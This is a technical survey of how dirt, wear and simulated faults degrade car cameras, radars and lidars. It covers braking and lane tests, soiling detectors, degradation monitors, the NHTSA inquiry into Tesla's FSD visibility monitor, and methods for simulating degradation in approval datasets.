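How the software combines its sensors could explain why the other two cars were unaffected. Suppose a clean camera detects the dummy in 95% of approaches and a clean radar independently detects it in 90%. A car that brakes only when both sensors detect the dummy would brake in 85.5% of approaches, while a car that brakes when either does would brake in 99.5%. If a panel lowers the radar's detection rate to 10%, the first car would brake in 9.5% of approaches and the second in 95.5%.

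A rule that requires agreement prevents braking for objects that only one sensor reports, but it makes the car depend on its worse sensor. Production software is more complicated than either rule, and the study does not establish which of them any of the three cars resembles. Because the camera was clear in every braking test, the successes of Vehicles 2 and 3 do not show that a dirty radar is harmless to them. A clean camera may be enough on a clear day, but mud or road salt could easily cover both sensors in the same week.

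#### Why adaptive cruise control survived

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, engaged and held an adequate gap on all three cars with every panel the researchers tried. The panels that disabled emergency braking on Vehicle 1 did not affect its cruise control. Stowe and colleagues say this is probably because the camera helps and the software has more time to find and track a car it is following.

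Motion probably also helps a radar pick out a car from a weak echo, because a moving car differs in speed from everything at the roadside. A stationary car has the same speed relative to the radar as a sign or a bridge. Cruise control can therefore work normally in moving traffic even if the car would not brake for the stationary end of a traffic jam.

#### How much the passes are worth

Each condition has one reported result. If that result comes from a single run, a success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. Together, the 30 successes of Vehicles 2 and 3 would limit the average failure rate to about 10% if all the conditions were equally hard.

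The low speed also made the test easy to pass. The speed of 25 mph was chosen on the advice of a safety committee, but test standards for a stopped car go up to 50 mph (80 km/h). At 50 mph the car needs about 42 metres to stop. A radar can no longer detect the stopped car at that distance once its echo has weakened by a factor of about 500, compared with about 50,000 for the shorter stopping distance at 25 mph, so a panel that passed at 25 mph could fail at 50 mph.

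Perez warns in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* that a system which performs well under controlled, favourable conditions may do worse in real driving, for example at night. That warning applies here because the dummy stood alone on a test track. The tests prove that a hidden layer on a radar can disable emergency braking in at least one production car, but they give little indication of how many other cars are as sensitive.

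### Lane markings

For the lane tests, the researchers put the optical panels over the cameras of Vehicles 1 and 3 and drove at 35 mph (56 km/h) along a straight road with a solid white line on the right and a dashed yellow one on the left. They made one run for each of 21 conditions, then watched the video to compare the markings on the road with those on the dashboard display.

With no panel, Vehicle 1 missed the left marking about 60% of the time, so a treatment could not reduce detection on that side much further. With one run per condition, a moderate change could also easily be due to chance. The right marking is a better guide to the treatments' effects. Tint, sealant and shellac greatly reduced Vehicle 1's detection of both markings, whereas the film from heated plastic mainly affected the left one.

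Vehicle 3 did better overall. Its worst results came with high sandblasting and with low and medium shellac, while tint affected it less. The tint was a green film. One layer passes 75% of green light but only 10% of yellow and 30% of red, so it probably removed much of the light that distinguishes yellow paint from grey asphalt. The film imitates the coloured sun band at the top of a windscreen, so Vehicle 1's poor result with it is not evidence about ageing.

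Two of Vehicle 3's results did not follow the order of severity. Low and high sealant caused errors, but medium sealant caused hardly any, and twelve coats of shellac caused fewer errors than three or six. The panel with twelve coats had fewer air bubbles. The number of coats was the wrong measure of severity, because a bubble bends light sharply at its edge, so a thin, bubbly varnish can distort the picture more than a thick, even one.

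On Vehicle 1, Stowe and colleagues skipped the higher levels of a treatment whenever a lower level stopped the car from detecting any marking. They also skipped the high level of steel-filled epoxy in the braking tests, assuming it would fail like the two lower levels. Vehicle 3's results with shellac show the risk of this shortcut, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed similar reversals on Vehicle 1.

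As in AAA's tests with wet windscreens, lane functions performed worse on every car tested. Radar cannot take over lane detection when the camera is covered, because painted lines reflect almost no radar signal.

### A warning after about fifteen minutes

To test whether Vehicle 1 would detect that its radar was degraded, the researchers fitted the panel with the most steel-filled epoxy and repeated the braking test. After about three runs, or roughly 15 minutes, the dashboard showed that cruise control was unavailable and emergency braking was off, and a warning light indicated that the car needed servicing. All the functions came back after the researchers removed the panel and restarted the car.

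Several manufacturers told Stowe and colleagues that a car disables its assistance functions when a health check finds degraded performance. The researchers conclude that their tests support this, particularly for collision warning and emergency braking, but the results for Vehicle 1 support it only in part. That car had already failed to warn or brake for the dummy with the two lighter layers of the same epoxy, and the message appeared only in the later, repeated tests with the heaviest layer. Until then, a driver would have had no emergency braking and no way of knowing it.

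It is unclear how long this gap would last on the road. Traffic might reveal the fault sooner because it gives a radar many more objects to detect than an empty track does. However, the researchers removed the panel before restarting the car, so they did not learn whether a restart alone clears the message. If it does, a driver with a ten-minute commute could have a blocked radar all winter and never see the warning.

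Vehicle 3 also displayed warnings during the braking tests, but it braked for the dummy in every condition. Its driver would have learned that the radar was degraded before losing the braking function. This is better than finding out afterwards, although drivers may learn to ignore frequent warnings if the car still brakes.

Vehicle 2 displayed no warning, and its braking never failed. Its software may have correctly determined that the camera and the weakened radar were enough, or it may not have detected the panel. To find out which, a tester would have to degrade the radar further, or cover the camera as well, until the braking failed, and check whether a warning appeared first.

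## Detecting degradation in service and counting it across fleets

The dashboard messages in the Virginia Tech cars came from degradation monitors. Such a monitor usually has to infer the sensor's condition θ from its output x, which also changes with the scene. A grey, low-contrast image can come from a dusty lens or a foggy morning. Radar and lidar have an advantage because they emit their own signal and can measure how much of it their own cover reflects.

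### Window checks and radar blockage

Dirt or foam on a lidar window reflects some laser light back to the detector before any echo from the road arrives. The sensor can report a dirty window when this early echo exceeds a limit.

This check measures returned light, but the sensor's range depends on how much light gets through. White salt scatters light strongly, so it triggers the alarm early. Soot absorbs light, so a film of it can shorten the range considerably while barely changing the early echo.

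Software can also monitor a lidar's echoes from the road for slow changes. Multiplying the received power, k × T²/R², by the squared distance R² leaves k × T², which does not depend on distance. If the window's transmittance T falls by 20%, this quantity falls by 36%. A weaker laser lowers k and has the same effect. An echo from a small reference surface inside the housing would separate the two causes, because that light never crosses the window. Wet asphalt also lowers k because it reflects less light than dry asphalt, so the software would have to average over dry days or compare several cars on the same road.

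A trained classifier can estimate what is on the window from the early echo, the number of points, their intensity and the directions that return nothing. It would need data like the open recordings of contaminated covers from Graz. Dirt patterns differ from cover to cover, so a classifier trained on one cover may fail on another.

A radar can monitor the reflection from its own bumper in a similar way, and it can also register that the usual echoes are missing. How quickly it does so depends on the surroundings. Suppose new objects appear at random at an average rate of λ per second. The probability that a healthy radar detects none for t seconds is then

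e^(−λt)

If the software reports a blockage once this probability falls to 0.1%, it must wait until λt reaches about 7. That takes 3.5 seconds in a city with two new objects per second and 3.5 minutes on an empty track with one object every 30 seconds. A partly blocked radar still receives the strongest echoes, so its software needs longer, which may be one reason the warning in the Virginia Tech test took about 15 minutes.

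### Comparing two sensors

A car with several kinds of sensor can use one to check another. For example, if a camera detects 100 cars between 50 and 100 metres ahead, a healthy radar might normally report 90 of them. That count would vary by chance by about 3 either way (√(100 × 0.9 × 0.1)). If the radar reports only 70, something has almost certainly changed, and the software can detect this after a few minutes of traffic.

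The comparison does not identify the faulty sensor, because the radar's share also falls if the camera starts to report cars that do not exist. The comparison can fail altogether when salt covers both sensors. Each then detects mainly the nearest and largest cars, and the two may agree on these more often than they did when clean, although both now miss the distant ones.

A camera-only car can compare cameras with overlapping views, but the same glare or dust may affect all of them, so its software depends more on recognising degradation within each image.

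### Soiling detectors for cameras

In *SoilingNet*, Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues (2019) treated soiling as something for a neural network to recognise, like a car or a pedestrian. They worked for Valeo on surround-view cameras, which sit low on the outside of a car with no windscreen to protect them. The network was meant to start a warm-water spray, lower the software's confidence in dirty parts of the picture and help restore those parts. False alarms waste water from a tank that somebody has to refill.

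The team collected 76,448 pictures by taking every tenth frame from short recordings, and people outlined the dirt by hand. They labelled a region "opaque" if nobody could tell what was behind it, and "transparent" if it was blurred or distorted but the colours of the scene still came through. The team often saw water that was opaque by this definition. Slightly more than half of the pictures contained some soiling.

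The network had to run on a small computer that was already detecting objects, so it shared its early layers with the object detector, and only a small final part was specific to soiling. When it classified tiles of 64 × 64 pixels, recall, the share of soiled tiles it detected, was about 99% for all four cameras. Precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, ranged from 59% for the front camera to 71% for the right one. The network often misclassified motion blur at high speed as transparent soiling.

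The results for whole pictures are harder to interpret. Bauer (2023), in *A Feature-based Approach for the Recognition of Image Quality Degradation*, calculated an accuracy of 99.93% from the counts in the SoilingNet paper. But in a comparison of training methods, the same paper gives a true positive rate of 52 to 58% and a false positive rate of 14 to 16%. A network that wrongly flags 14% of clean pictures cannot be 99.93% accurate on a test set that is about half clean, so the two results must describe different tests.

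#### Measuring coverage in tiles

A year later, the Valeo group's *TiledSoilingNet* (Das, Křížek and colleagues, 2020) changed the network's output to the percentage of each class in a tile, because choosing only the most likely class can hide dirt. A tile that is 47% clean, 35% opaque, 13% semi-transparent and 5% transparent would be labelled clean, although dirt covers more than half of it. The final part of the network runs about ten times faster than one that labels every pixel.

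The study used 105,987 pictures, each divided into 4 × 4 tiles. The typical error in the estimated coverage was about 10 percentage points for every class. The network also classified each tile by its main class. It was right for 91% of clean tiles and 89% of opaque ones, but for only 70% of semi-transparent and 58% of transparent ones. For the left camera, it recognised 24% of transparent tiles and classified 37% of them as opaque. It also misclassified clouds and sun glare as opaque dirt. The human labels were inconsistent too, because people find it hard to distinguish transparent from semi-transparent tiles.

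Das and colleagues took frames half a second apart and split them into training and test sets. If frames from one recording ended up in both sets, the network was tested partly on patches of dirt that were also in its training data. They suspected a related problem because random changes to the training images, which usually make a network more robust, lowered its scores. They attributed this to a lack of variety in the data, which rewards memorization.

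#### The public WoodScape data

Valeo released 5,000 of the soiled pictures as part of WoodScape, a public dataset of driving scenes from fisheye cameras. Bauer used them with 8,234 clean WoodScape pictures to test a much simpler detector. For each pixel, it calculates quantities such as

(I − μ)/(σ + e)

where I is the pixel's brightness, μ and σ are the mean and the contrast in a small area around it, and e is a constant that prevents division by zero. In a clean, sharp picture, these values follow a characteristic distribution, and dirt or blur changes its shape. Bauer summarised each picture in 20 such statistics and trained a standard classifier on them.

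The detector correctly classified 98.7% of the WoodScape test pictures. When trained on front and rear cameras only and tested on all four, it reached 91.8%, while SoilingNet fell from 99.9% to 84.0% in the equivalent test. The comparison is approximate because the two detectors did not use exactly the same pictures. Both drops suggest that a manufacturer should retest a soiling detector before reusing it on a car with different camera positions. If the clean and soiled pictures in a dataset come from different drives, a detector can also separate them partly by lighting or location, and its accuracy then overstates how well it recognises dirt.

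### From coverage to severity

*A Static-to-Temporal Framework for Interpretable Camera Lens Soiling Severity Estimation* (2026) addresses a weakness of percentages, which is that 10% mud and 10% water count the same. It trains a network on the WoodScape pictures to estimate a severity score between 0 and 1. Each of 8 × 8 tiles gets a value

s = 0.15 × transparent + 0.5 × semi-transparent + 1 × opaque

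in which each class stands for its share of the tile. The score for the whole picture is 50% the plain average of s, 40% an average that favours the centre of the picture and 10% a term dominated by the worst tiles.

The main test used 50,458 frames from cameras on hundreds of Chinese lorries in normal service. The frames formed 522 sequences, each with a visual grade from 1 (lightest) to 5 (most severe). The rank correlation between the network's scores and these grades was 0.79, where 1 means identical order. That is a good result for a network trained only on pictures from other vehicles.

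The grades measure how dirty a picture looks, not how many pedestrians a detector misses. The formula gives transparent soiling over the entire picture a score of only about 0.14, because the paper assumes that water-like stains usually do less harm than mud. But in the droplet tests by Kim and colleagues, water on bare glass reduced detection scores by up to 90%. A developer who wants to restrict braking above a certain severity would have to choose the formula's weights by testing the braking software's own detector.

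The word "temporal" in the title refers to fractions of a second. A network that judges each frame separately gives fluctuating scores as the background changes, even if the dirt does not move. The framework therefore smooths them:

new score = (1 − α) × previous score + α × score of this frame

A second, small network chooses α between 0.05 and 0.40 for each frame. It learned this from 482 artificial sequences of 32 frames in which the dirt stays fixed and only the background moves. The smoothing reduced the fluctuation by 51.5%. At α = 0.05, the smoothed output would take 45 frames, or 1.5 seconds at 30 frames per second, to register 90% of a sudden splash of mud. The network is supposed to raise α when this happens, which shortens the delay to about five frames.

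None of this represents a film that builds up over a winter. A monitor could store the smoothed score once a day and look for a trend, but the result would depend on the baseline chosen for comparison.

### Testing the distribution of inputs

A monitor need not recognise any particular kind of degradation. It can store statistics of the data on which the perception model was trained, such as average sharpness, and test whether recent data still match them. Bauer's 20 statistics would be suitable, although Bauer used them only to classify single pictures. A simple test computes

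z = (m − m₀)/(s/√n)

where m is the recent average, m₀ the stored one, s the spread between frames and n the number of independent frames. If z is above 3 or below −3, chance is an unlikely explanation.

With enough frames, almost any change exceeds this limit. If sharpness averages 50 with a spread of 10, a harmless drop to 49.5 gives z = −5 after 10,000 independent frames. The test also reacts to changes in the scene, so a driver who moves from a city to the countryside changes the distribution of x just as a worn lens does. Comparing frames from the same stretch of road in similar light removes much of this ambiguity.

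Such statistics barely change when a camera is misaligned. Detecting that error takes the geometric methods of online self-calibration.

### When most alarms are false

Most of a monitor's alarms can be false even when its error rates are low, if healthy sensors far outnumber degraded ones. Suppose 1% of a fleet's 10,000 sensors are degraded, and the monitor detects 95% of these but also raises a false alarm for 2% of healthy sensors. It flags 95 of the 100 degraded sensors and 198 of the 9,900 healthy ones, so only 95 of its 293 alarms, or 32%, are correct.

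Better sensitivity would hardly help, because even if the monitor found all 100 degraded sensors, only 34% of its alarms would be correct. For 90% to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%. But if 30% of the cameras were dirty, as might happen after a week of snow and road salt, 95% of the original monitor's alarms would be correct.

Published test results tend to look better than this because soiled images are common in the datasets. When all kinds of soiling are counted as one class, the network by Das and colleagues flagged 99% of dirty tiles and 9% of clean ones. A third of its test tiles were dirty, so 85% of the flags were correct. With the same error rates and only 1% of tiles dirty, about 10% of the flags would be correct.

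Requiring two alarms in a row would raise the share of correct alarms from 32% to 96% if the errors were independent. But errors are often not independent, because a camera that faces a low sun on Monday's commute will probably face it again on Tuesday.

The right alarm limit depends on what the alarm triggers. A false alarm that sprays the lens wastes some water, but the owner loses a day if it sends the car to a workshop. A monitor can therefore start cleaning at the first sign of degradation and warn the driver only if the picture does not improve. This also helps to distinguish contamination from wear, since washing does not remove scratches.

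### Drift that a moving average hides

To avoid false alarms from seasons and changes of route, a monitor might compare each day's value with the average of the previous 30 days. This detects sudden changes but can miss slow ones completely. Suppose a sensor's output starts at 90 points and falls by 0.1 points a day, and the monitor raises an alarm when the output is 5 points below the 30-day average.

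| Day | Output | Average of previous 30 days | Gap | Loss since new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 84.0 | 85.55 | 1.55 | 6.0 |
| 180 | 72.0 | 73.55 | 1.55 | 18.0 |
| 365 | 53.5 | 55.05 | 1.55 | 36.5 |

The average falls as fast as the output does, so the gap never grows. For a loss of r points a day and a window of N days, it stays at

r × (N + 1)/2

The alarm would go off only if the loss exceeded 0.32 points a day or the window were at least 100 days. A monitor that compares the output with its original value reaches the 5-point limit after 50 days.

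A cumulative sum test, which adds up small losses, detects drift faster still. Each day, the monitor calculates how far the output is below its original value, subtracts an allowance of 0.5 points for normal variation and adds the result to a running total, which it never lets fall below zero. With the same drift, the total exceeds 5 on day 15, when the output has lost only 1.5 points.

Both methods need a reliable original value for comparison. A sensor may behave differently in winter, which would look like degradation against a fixed reference, so the monitor also needs data from earlier years or from similar cars nearby. If a software update or workshop visit resets the reference to the current value, the monitor will miss any degradation that occurred before the reset.

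### The investigation of Tesla's monitor

The largest public case about a degradation monitor concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. NHTSA opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). In an engineering analysis, the agency examines a suspected defect in depth before deciding whether to seek a recall. This one covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles with FSD.

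Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. During the change, the company introduced a system meant to detect when camera visibility was inadequate. NHTSA reviewed nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal. In these crashes, the system either did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed further crashes of this kind, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

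NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, and its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described the suspected defect as a failure to react properly to poor visibility. Since March 2026, NHTSA has described the suspected defect more narrowly, as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver.

At 65 mph (105 km/h), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² travels 96 metres before stopping. To avoid hitting a stationary car, the driver has to receive such a warning at least 3.3 seconds before impact. If the monitor needs 1.5 seconds of frames to confirm degradation, it has to start collecting them at least 4.8 seconds before impact.

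Tesla started developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspected that the updated system still failed in some conditions, and did not yet know when Tesla had installed the update or in which cars.

In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for the figures needed to judge such a monitor, including its true and false positives, its alarm thresholds and the number of fog, glare and dust scenes in its training data. It also asked how much time passes between the first sign of an obstruction, its detection and the alert. Another question was why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. False alarms could explain both changes, but Tesla's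 motive is not public. NHTSA also asked whether changes meant to reduce unnecessary braking caused the system to miss more real hazards.

Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) records that Tesla asked for more time for some of them on 5 August and that the agency granted it the next day. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after another Tesla crash on 13 October, describes the investigation as still open.

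The case is evidence about monitors rather than ageing. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle "cannot clear", such as fog, airborne dust and glare, and contrasts them with rain, which wipers can remove. Mud on a lens would not normally qualify. Pitted glass makes glare worse, so wear might have contributed to a crash in glare, but the data NHTSA lists for each crash do not include windscreen condition.

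The nine crashes do not give a failure rate either. The 3.2 million vehicles are all those with FSD, whether or not their owners use it. Tesla also told NHTSA that gaps in its data had prevented it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA has asked for the monthly mileage driven with FSD, which would at least supply a denominator for the rate.

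### How common degradation is

Manufacturers could estimate the share of degraded sensors from their monitors' alarms, after correcting for errors. If a is the share of sensors with an alarm, s the monitor's sensitivity and f its false alarm rate, the share that is really degraded is

p = (a − f)/(s − f)

In the example with 293 alarms among 10,000 sensors, this gives (0.0293 − 0.02)/(0.95 − 0.02) = 1%, the correct share. But if the false alarm rate is 2.5% instead of 2%, the same number of alarms means that only 0.5% of the sensors are degraded, and if the rate is 1.5%, the degraded share is also 1.5%. A manufacturer therefore has to inspect a sample of cars with and without alarms before it can use its logs to count degraded sensors.

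In the lorry data used for the severity score, the worst grade applies to 17 of the 522 sequences (3%) but to 6% of the frames, because those sequences are longer. Neither figure measures the share of lorries with very dirty cameras, since the frames were chosen to test a network and one lorry may appear in several sequences.

#### Insurance claims

Insurers' data cover far more cars than any test and show real crashes. The Highway Loss Data Institute found lower claim rates for older Subarus and Hondas with driver assistance, which makes it unlikely that most such systems stop working after a few years.

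A problem in a small share of cars would hardly show in claims data. Suppose emergency braking prevents 40% of the relevant crashes when it works, and 5% of older cars have lost it completely. The average benefit in older cars is then 38%. To distinguish 38% from 40% reliably, an analyst would need about 29,000 relevant claims in each of four groups (newer and older cars, with and without the system). Older cars also have different drivers and may be more likely to have had cheap repairs, which could change the benefit by more than two percentage points. Claims records normally do not include the condition of a camera or radar, so the cause of even a clear decline with age would remain unknown.

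#### Repairs, inspections and recalls

In a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, about two thirds of owners with a new windscreen reported problems, which shows that repairs are a weak point worth investigating. The survey cannot reveal silent faults, because few drivers would notice that a camera had turned by half a degree. Its results also need to be compared with reports from owners of unrepaired cars of the same age, some of whom would report problems too.

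Repair shops have measured data, but the cars they see are not typical of those on the road. A shop that specialises in calibration mostly sees cars after a collision, a new windscreen or a warning light. Even if half of these cars have a misaligned sensor, the share among all cars on the road could be 1%.

An inspection that reads stored fault codes would cover more ordinary cars. But it would count only the faults the car has already detected, so a low number of codes can mean healthy sensors or monitors that miss faults.

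Recalls reveal defects that many cars share, such as a weak bracket or faulty software, but not how many windscreens are pitted, because pitting is not a manufacturing defect. The number of recalled cars is also a poor measure of how many have failed. Digital Trends mentions a Tesla recall of about 2.03 million vehicles that followed an investigation of crashes into parked emergency vehicles, but most of the recalled cars had never been in such a crash.

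Measuring a random sample of cars of known age would avoid most of these problems. If technicians checked the alignment of 300 ten-year-old cars and found no camera more than half a degree off, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such cars have a camera that far off. Estimating a share of around 1% to within 0.3 percentage points would take about 4,200 cars. The technicians would also have to measure the sensors before cleaning or recalibrating anything, since routine service can remove the degradation they are counting.

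## Simulating degradation in datasets used for approval

Developers use an approval dataset to show an authority or assessor, before release, that a perception function meets its requirements. No car with the new sensors has aged by then, so developers who want the dataset to include degraded data have to simulate it, either by treating real sensors or by altering recordings from new ones.

The argument that simulation can stand in for years of service has four premises:

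1. For every relevant kind of degradation, the developer can produce the data that an aged sensor would have recorded.
2. The developer knows how common and how severe each kind will be in the future fleet.
3. The perception model makes the same mistakes on simulated degradation as on real degradation.
4. The dataset covers the combinations that occur on the road.

If all four are true, the share of objects that the model will miss across the fleet is

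p(θ₁) × m(θ₁) + p(θ₂) × m(θ₂) + …

Let m(θ) be the miss rate with a sensor in condition θ, and p(θ) the share of driving done with sensors in that condition. The accuracy of m depends on the quality of the simulation, but estimating p requires knowledge of the fleet.

Simulation can be useful even if some of its assumptions are false. A detector that misses pedestrians behind simulated mud has a weakness worth investigating, even if such mud is rare. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the simulation may have left out the conditions that would make the detector fail.

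### What each method keeps and loses

| Method | Keeps | Loses |
|---|---|---|
| Treated plates in front of a real sensor | Real light, optics and electronics | Ageing inside the sensor, an identical clean recording |
| Generated dirt on recorded images | The scene, its labels and an exact clean copy | Glare that changes with the sun, the camera's reaction to the dirt |
| Optical or signal models with measured parameters | Dependence on light, distance and direction | Effects that the model omits |
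| Fault injection into recorded data | Many kinds of fault, exact repeatability | The link between severity levels and years of service |

Plates such as those from the Virginia Tech tests dim the light before it reaches the camera, so the camera can adjust to the loss. If a plate blocks 20% of the light, the camera may lengthen its exposure from 8 to 10 milliseconds. The picture is then as bright as before, but moving objects blur over a distance a quarter longer. Darkening a finished picture by 20% instead produces a dark image without the extra blur, which is not what the camera would have recorded.

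The disadvantage is that the clean and degraded runs happen at different times. In the Virginia Tech tests, the number of clean returns from the same lidar at the same distance differed by a third between two comparisons, enough to hide the effect of a light coating. Digital methods avoid this problem because they make the degraded data from the clean recording.

Optical and signal models can be accurate when their parameters come from measurements, as in the windscreen simulation based on measured wavefronts and the blemish model by Augustine and colleagues. Parameters taken from data sheets are much less reliable. *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis*, by Zendel, Huemer and colleagues, reports significant artefacts at distances up to 2.2 metres in a Livox lidar whose manual gives a minimum working distance of 1 metre. A simulation based on the manual would produce clean points between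 1 and 2.2 metres, where even a new sensor produces faulty ones. TechWorks' *Report on noise factor analysis* (2026) describes new laboratory methods for testing such disturbances in cameras, lidars and radars, and includes data from winter test campaigns.

A model of degradation can also be too simple. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) simulates faults in the cameras that spacecraft use to navigate. It acknowledges that ageing optics can affect images in diverse ways, but models all these effects as uniform blur and leaves a more detailed model to future work. In a car, the same simplification would represent a pitted windscreen as slight blur and omit the glare, which causes most of the harm.

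The way a simulation removes lidar points matters as much as how many it removes. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) tested a detector trained on clean nuScenes data by laying dirt masks over the camera images and deleting lidar points at random. With the camera alone, moderate occlusion caused a large drop in performance. With lidar alone, the detector performed fairly well until 60% of the points were missing, and much worse beyond 70%. Using both sensors made the detector more resilient in all conditions.

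Random deletion removes the same share of points from near and far objects, whereas a dirty cover or a weak laser removes the faintest echoes first. Suppose a lidar records 800 points from a car 20 metres away and 50 from a car 80 metres away. Deleting 60% at random leaves 320 and 20, which may be enough to detect both. If dirt instead cuts the lidar's range to 70 metres, the near car keeps all its points and the far car loses all 50, although these are only 6% of the total. A detector that tolerates 60% random loss therefore might not tolerate an old lidar.

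### How "Let's Get Dirty" generates soiling

To collect real pictures of soiling, staff put dirt on a camera lens and drove around. They had no clean version of the same frames, so they could not measure how much the dirt affected an algorithm. In *Let's Get Dirty*, Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues instead added artificial dirt to clean pictures.

The method starts with CycleGAN, a set of neural networks that translates pictures from one style to another. One network adds dirt to a clean picture, and another removes it. Two more are trained to distinguish the results from real pictures, which pushes the first two to produce convincing ones. Training doesn't require matching pairs of clean and dirty pictures because it relies on the rule that adding dirt and then removing it should give back the original.

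CycleGAN redraws the whole picture, including the parts that should stay clean. If it slightly changed a pedestrian outside the dirt, a tester could not tell which change had caused a missed detection. The method therefore keeps only the dirt:

1. CycleGAN produces a soiled version of the clean picture, at a quarter of its width and height.
2. A segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to a class, marks the dirt. Blurring its output gives a mask with values from 0 (clean) to 1 (dirt).
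3. Another network enlarges the soiled picture and the mask to full size.
4. The software combines the two pictures: result = (1 − mask) × clean picture + mask × soiled picture.

The last step applies the mixing formula for dirt on a lens, with the mask in place of α. The picture does not change outside the mask, so its existing labels remain valid. The mask also labels the dirt, so people don't have to outline it by hand. On a sample of generated pictures, the masks overlapped hand-drawn outlines by 93.2%.

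However, the simulation omits some of the optics. The brightness of the dirt comes from patterns in the training pictures and does not necessarily rise when the sun is low. Unlike in a real camera, the mask's blur does not depend on the aperture or the distance between dirt and lens. Uřičář and colleagues warn against expecting this version to work smoothly for water, which the mixing formula does not describe.

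They also propose DirtyGAN, which changes only the area inside a chosen mask. A separate network compresses real dirt patterns into short codes, and mixing two codes gives a new pattern:

z = w × z₁ + (1 − w) × z₂

Here z₁ and z₂ are the codes of two real patterns, and w is a number between 0 and 1. Changing w step by step makes the pattern move, which could imitate running drops. The 10,000 soiled pictures intended for release with WoodScape come from the simpler method.

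#### Results on real dirt

To find out whether the generated pictures were useful, the team trained a network to mark soiling and tested it on 2,000 pictures with real soiling.

| Training pictures | Score on real soiling |
|---|---|
| 8,000 generated | 47.41% |
| 8,000 real | 73.95% |
| 8,000 real, expanded to 16,000 by flipping and contrast changes | 78.20% |
| 8,000 real and 8,000 generated | 91.71% |

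Adding generated pictures raised the score by almost 18 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the same number of flipped or recoloured ones. That is a strong result for developers who need more training data.

The score of 47.41% is more informative for approval. If generated dirt were equivalent to real dirt, 8,000 generated pictures should have trained the network about as well as 8,000 real ones, but the score was more than 26 points lower. Uřičář and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of variety in the generated pictures. If the real training and test pictures came from the same drives, the network trained on real pictures also had an unfair advantage, which may explain part of the gap.

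A second experiment measured how generated dirt affects a network that divides a street scene into classes such as road and car. The score was mIoU, the average overlap between predicted and true areas. On WoodScape, a network trained on clean pictures scored 56.6% on clean test pictures and 34.8% on soiled ones. Training on soiled pictures raised the score to 48.2% on soiled ones but lowered it to 52.1% on clean ones.

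All the soiled pictures in this experiment were generated, so the improvement may partly come from the network learning patterns specific to the generator. With Cityscapes, another street dataset, the network trained on soiled pictures scored higher on soiled pictures (38.0%) than on clean ones (35.5%). Dirt cannot make a road easier to see, so the difference may come from how the experiment scored dirty areas, or from the network learning features that only generated pictures have.

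The team also asked people to tell real soiled images from generated ones. Laypeople could not, but experts sometimes could, partly because they already knew the real recordings. This result is weak evidence about the third premise, because a neural network can react to fine texture that people don't notice.

### A toolkit with 94 kinds of fault

The soiling generator closely imitates one kind of degradation, whereas Possenti and colleagues try to cover as many kinds as possible. They sort sensor faults by root cause into five categories: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and "synergistic" faults with several causes. They also provide free software with 94 routines that insert such faults into recordings, 41 for cameras, 27 for lidars and 26 for radars. Environmental faults have the most routines, with 34, followed by hardware faults with 26. Calibration faults have nine.

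The software selects a run of consecutive frames, called a burst, and applies a fault to it at one of four severity levels, from "mild" to "extreme". A crack or a deposit stays in the same place throughout the burst, while random noise changes in every frame. For each frame, a log records the fault, the affected part, the severity and the random numbers used, so another laboratory can recreate the altered recording exactly.

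Some routines follow physical laws. The lidar fog routine multiplies the intensity of an echo from distance r by e^(−2σr), where σ describes the fog's density and equals 3.912 divided by the visibility. At a visibility of 300 metres, an echo from 100 metres away keeps about 7% of its intensity. When a fraction f of a radar's antenna elements fails, the signal falls by −20 log₁₀(1 − f) decibels, so losing a quarter of the elements leaves 56% of the power.

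Most of the other presets make an effect stronger from one level to the next. Possenti and colleagues have not calibrated any of the levels against measurements of degraded hardware, so it is unknown how many years on the road "severe" laser ageing represents. They describe the toolkit's results as "sensitivity evidence" rather than quantitative safety figures. A developer can use the toolkit to find out which faults a detector tolerates worst, but not how often the detector will fail in old cars.

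The toolkit can also make slow ageing too easy to detect. For faults such as a weakening laser, it can raise the severity from mild to extreme within one recording. A degradation monitor can then compare each frame with healthy frames from a few minutes earlier, but an old car on the road has no such recent healthy frames.

Because the camera routines alter images after capture, they leave out the change in exposure that a plate would cause. The radar routines work on data from Boreas, a driving dataset recorded with a rotating radar, and do not yet handle Doppler measurements. Most car radars use Doppler and do not rotate, so the results may not transfer to them.

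### Whether the model makes the same mistakes

An earlier paper, *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020), simulated faults in the lens, camera body, image chip and image processing. Large changes in brightness drastically reduced detection. With some lens faults, no detector scored above 0.6 in average precision, even though a person could still make out the vehicles. Two of the detectors used a pair of cameras to measure distance, and a fault in one camera severely affected both detectors. A second camera therefore doesn't protect against such faults if the software needs good images from both cameras.

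None of the detectors in the same study had been trained with altered colours. Detectors with broader training might have coped better, so such results apply to a particular trained network rather than to a fault in general. In *Automotive DNN-Based Object Detection in the Presence of Lens Obstruction*, Baris, Li and colleagues measured how much training helps when a picture suffers from both lens obstruction and video compression. Adapting the training to these effects improved performance by up to 35%. But when obstruction affected more than 80% of the pixels, performance still fell by up to 90%.

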